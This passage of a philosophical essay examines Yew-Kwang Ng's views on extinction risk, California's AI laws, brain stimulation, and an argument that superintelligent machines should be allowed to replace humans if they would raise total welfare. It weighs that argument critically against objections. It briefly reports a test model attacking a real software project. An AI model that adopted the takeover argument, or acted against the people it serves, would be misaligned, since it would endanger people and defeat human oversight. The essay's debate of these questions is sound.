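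In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but on 29 September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers of the most advanced AI must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law also sets up ways to report critical safety incidents and extends protection for whistleblowers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

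New York followed with its own safety and reporting law in December 2025. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills that outline a system of independent audits.

Ng had reason to worry that alarm about AI would produce strict laws, since SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law. But the rules California adopted in SB 53 are mild. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, also spoke of a responsibility to support innovation while reducing risk (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a policy, and SB 53 was written to carry out their recommendations. This process is close to the careful analysis that Karnofsky wanted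 before any regulation.

Such laws are also hard to call premature now. Karnofsky objected in 2016 that the AI systems of the time posed few risks, but in July 2026 a model under test attacked a real software project. SB 53 could still prove counterproductive, or useless if companies publish their safety plans and carry on as before. It has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence either way. But disclosure reduces world welfare by far less than 1% of one year's total, so on Ng's figures the law would be worth having even if it cut the risk of extinction by much less than one in a million.

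## Technologies that could raise welfare, and machines that might replace us

Most of the calculations so far have valued the future at the present level of welfare, but Ng expects people to become much happier if they survive the next century or two. In the lecture, this is his second reason for putting survival first, and the length of the future is the first. His main examples of how this could happen are electrical stimulation of the brain and genetic engineering. If these made life ten times happier for most of the future, extinction would destroy about ten times as much welfare. A policy that reduced world welfare by 1% for a year would then be worthwhile if it cut the extinction risk by one in ten million, instead of one in a million.

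### Pleasure that does not fade

Most pleasures weaken as people have more of them. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, Ng attributes this to evolution, since an animal that never tired of eating would eat too much. But nothing stimulated the brain's pleasure centres directly while humans were evolving, so there was no selection pressure to limit their response. Ng concludes that an electric current applied to these centres should keep producing intense pleasure.

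Ng (2022) gives the evidence in chapter 12 of *Happiness*. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received a current in certain parts of its brain. In later experiments, rats crossed a painful electrified grid to get the stimulation and preferred it to food and sex. A monkey pressed its button three times a second for 16 hours a day, and researchers had to keep it from starving. Ng comments, "I do not mind being that monkey!" Doctors already use brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease. Ng wants researchers to develop a safe device for healthy people, which he expects to cost no more than a television set.

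The evolutionary argument is not enough by itself. Heroin also bypasses the senses, and humans did not evolve with syringes, yet users come to need larger doses. Ng's stronger evidence is that animals keep pressing the button for years, but this shows only that they want the stimulation, not that they enjoy it. Wiblin asked whether stimulation might be reinforcing but "not actually enjoyable". Ng replied that people who had tried it reportedly enjoyed it very much. Such reports are better evidence than the animals' behaviour. However, a study that Ng quotes in the book describes patients in emotional or physical pain, and relief may explain much of their pleasure.

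Ng doubts that people would become seriously addicted. He notes that human subjects used stimulation for at most half an hour a day and did not seem to find it compelling compared with other pleasures. This eases the worry about overuse but makes it harder to believe his claim that the technology could do more for welfare than all previous inventions combined. He suggested to Wiblin that if people did overuse the machines, the machines might be supplied with electricity only between 7 and 10 in the evening.

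### Changing the capacity for happiness

Ng expects even larger gains from genetic engineering. Studies of twins suggest that each person's happiness rises and falls around a set point that depends largely on genes. Brain stimulation can produce only as much pleasure as a brain can feel, whereas genetic engineering could increase that capacity. Ng thinks brain stimulation will be feasible much sooner, and he urges more caution about genetic engineering because it could backfire. Wiblin added that people can stop brain stimulation faster than they can reverse a change to someone's genes.

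In 1991 Ng listed genetic engineering among the undertakings that might destroy humanity, but in the 2022 book he writes that it promises huge gains at "negligible and avoidable risks". He still asks for great care there and opposes drastic changes in the near future. He considers the risks of genetic engineering far smaller than those of economic growth that neglects the environment, which include extinction.

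The extinction threat Ng discusses in Chapter 12 is global warming. He describes humanity as choosing between "Hell (extinction)" and "Heaven", by which he means survival followed by great leaps in welfare. He does not mention AI in the chapter or repeat the point from the lecture that technologies for raising welfare may themselves make extinction more likely.

### From an inverted U to a U

In the lecture, Ng compares these technologies with nuclear power and superintelligent AI, which also combine great potential with great risks. He thinks such technologies make both a very good future and an early extinction more likely. Without them, a graph of the probability of each level of future welfare would probably look like an inverted U, with middling futures the most likely. The technologies would make it look more like a U by moving most of the probability to the two ends. Expected welfare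 could rise or fall, depending largely on how well people handled the risks.

Ng gives no figures, so the ones in this table are invented. Early extinction counts as 0 units of welfare, a middling future as 10 and a very good future as 30.

| | Early extinction | Middling future | Very good future | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 10% | 80% | 10% | 11 |
| With it, risks handled well | 30% | 10% | 60% | 19 |
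| With it, risks handled badly | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7 |

The result depends heavily on how good the best future would be. If it were worth 100 units instead of 30, expected welfare would be 18 without the technology and 21 with it, even if people handled the risks badly and faced a 70% chance of early extinction. Anyone who maximises expected welfare has to accept that gamble if there is no safer way to get the technology, though many people would call it reckless. Handling the risks well would raise expected welfare from 21 to 61, so a better possible future also makes care more valuable.

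This fits poorly with Ng's advice to leave AI largely for the future. If a technology's value depends so much on how people handle it, they have good reason to prepare before it arrives.

### The argument for letting machines take over

So far, the good futures have been human ones. Ng also considers a future in which superintelligent machines have replaced humans, and asks whether this would be a loss at all. His argument runs as follows:

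1. Welfare is the only thing that ultimately matters.
2. It matters equally whether a human, an animal or a machine has it.
3. Machines that could feel might in time have enormous amounts of welfare.
4. People should therefore not stop such machines from taking over if this would raise total welfare.

Ng compares this takeover with the evolution of humans from apes, which people regard as a great advance. He asks whether apes, especially altruistic ones, should have prevented it if they could. But he says people should stop a superintelligent AI from doing anything that would destroy overall welfare. Much of the passage consists of questions that he urges readers to think about deeply, but he states the conclusion firmly.

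The idea is older than Ng's lecture. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article about extinction and AI, mentions earlier versions by Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. In a *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller goes further than Ng and argues that if people become able to create artificial beings with better lives, they should bring about their own extinction to make room for them.

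The comparison with apes is weaker than it looks, because Ng's own concern about farm animals makes it uncertain whether the human era has raised total welfare so far. He could answer that most wild animals probably suffer on balance, as he tentatively argued in 1995, and that only an advanced civilisation could help them. But altruistic apes could not have known whether their successors would help, so they would have had to gamble, as humans would with machines.

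Ng's conclusion also requires machines to replace humans instead of living alongside them. Shiller's reason for replacement is that humans use resources that could support better lives. That might matter a great deal on a crowded planet, but superintelligent machines could presumably leave the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. They could let humans keep the planet and still have almost all the energy in the solar system. A strict total utilitarian might want the machines to have the Earth as well, if they could produce more happiness with it, but they could achieve nearly all the gain without replacing anyone.

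Sharing would also satisfy a principle Ng defends in the 2022 book, that adding happy individuals is good if it makes nobody already alive worse off. Defending replacement requires the much more controversial claim that enough happiness for newcomers can justify getting rid of those already here.

### Machines that feel nothing

In an appendix to the book, Ng writes that beauty, history and nature have no value without someone to appreciate them. On his premises, a takeover by machines without feelings would therefore be a total loss, even if they went on to fill the galaxy with science and art.

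If Ng is right that machines will not have feelings for many centuries, people therefore have no reason to allow a takeover until then. Those who expect machines to feel much earlier could see a reason to allow one sooner, but they would still have to know which machines feel. A machine's claim to have feelings would prove little, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

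Machines with feelings might also be miserable. If Ng is right that evolution has produced many wild animals that feel more pain than pleasure, training or engineering could produce machines that do too. In the lecture he accepts that permanent great suffering would be worse than extinction, though he considers it less likely.

If we judge by expected welfare, uncertainty alone does not defeat the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a kind of machine would be happy and its future would be worth 1,000 human futures, and a 90% chance that it would feel nothing. Letting it take over would have an expected value of 100 human futures, compared with one for keeping it out forever.

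But people could also wait. Suppose that they learned within a century to tell which machines feel. If these machines turned out to feel nothing, humanity would still be there and might have, say, a 20% chance of building happy ones later. The expected value of waiting would then be:

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 281

Even if humanity had a one in six chance of dying out during that century, the value of waiting would be about 234, more than twice that of an immediate takeover. Waiting would be better still if brain stimulation and genetic engineering made the human future happier in the meantime. However, the example assumes that people can find a reliable test for feeling. Without one, they could not know whether a takeover met Ng's condition of raising total welfare.

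### The people already alive

A violent takeover could kill more than eight billion people. If they had about 40 years left to live on average, the loss would equal roughly 40 years of present world welfare, not counting the suffering involved. That is 0.4% of the 10,000-year human future implied by Ng's upper estimate of extinction risk. A total utilitarian would prefer a peaceful takeover, but would have to accept a violent one if it were the only way to a sufficiently happy machine future. Many people would take this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Shiller's argument does not obviously require accepting a violent takeover, because it applies only when the harm to people now is comparatively small.

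In discussing the Repugnant Conclusion, Ng allows people to favour themselves over people who do not yet exist. In Appendix E of the 2022 book, he compares this to a rich person who agrees that donating most of a fortune would do good but donates only a little. Ng does not apply this argument to AI, but it would allow people to resist an AI takeover even if pure morality required them to accept it.

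Ng presents this as a conflict between morality and self-interest, so resisting a takeover would be understandable but not ideal. Favouring oneself doesn't always change the answer, however. In Appendix B, Ng says he would accept slavery for life for $100 billion, provided he had at least six months to spend the money first. He thinks this might be worthwhile even if he valued the welfare of others at only 1% of his own, because the money could do so much good. By the same reasoning, someone who valued the welfare of machines at only 1% of that of humans would still favour a takeover that produced more than a hundred times the welfare it destroyed.

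Ng's views on politics give a better reason to resist. Wiblin asked him whether governments might use his ideas to oppress people while claiming to improve their welfare. Ng called this a serious concern and said he insists on utilitarianism only as moral philosophy. In practice, he supports laws, freedom and democracy because they protect welfare in the long run. An AI system that promised the world would be happier after it took over, or a company that made this promise for it, would deserve at least as much suspicion as such a government.

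### What else extinction might destroy

Many people reject Ng's first two premises. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on extinction by whether the people who hold them see anything bad in the process of dying out, in the absence of humans afterwards, or in both.

According to what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. It would be dreadful if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, and knowing that everything was ending might cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not. But on these views, nothing bad would have happened if the AI used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children and humanity died out peacefully. Torres broadly accepts this position. The philosopher Jan Narveson reaches it from a form of utilitarianism in which people have no duty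 to create new happy people. By the same reasoning, people would have no duty to create happy machines, so the machines' happiness could not make up for the killing of humans.

Other philosophers hold "further-loss views", on which extinction is also bad because of everything that would no longer exist. Ng holds such a view, but he counts only lost welfare as a further loss. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and points out that singing, friendships and family celebrations would disappear with humanity. Hans Jonas valued humans as the only known beings that can take moral responsibility for what they do. Machines might continue science, and perhaps moral responsibility, but they could not continue human families. Someone who agrees with Scheffler could therefore regret humanity's replacement even by much happier beings.

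The word "extinction" can hide this disagreement. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. Under these definitions, machines could replace every human without causing human extinction. In the lecture, Ng quotes Bostrom's similar definition of an existential risk. A takeover by unfeeling machines, which Ng would consider a total loss, might not fall under the first part of that definition, the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. It would fall under the second part, a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future.

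Torres also describes "pro-extinctionists", who think a world without humans would be better, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. Some of them think existence contains too much suffering to be worthwhile, so they would have little reason to welcome machines that could suffer too.

The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* makes a simpler objection. Its author opposes replacement because of "a preference toward my own kind", and would not let anyone kill or sterilise family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Ng could reply that people have used the same preference to excuse indifference to foreigners and animals. That is a good reason to distrust it, but the family example is hard to dismiss because most people think loyalty to particular individuals is part of morality. If they are right, humans may be justified in stopping even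 a takeover that would raise total welfare, whereas on Ng's view they would be acting like the rich person who keeps the money despite knowing that giving more would be better.
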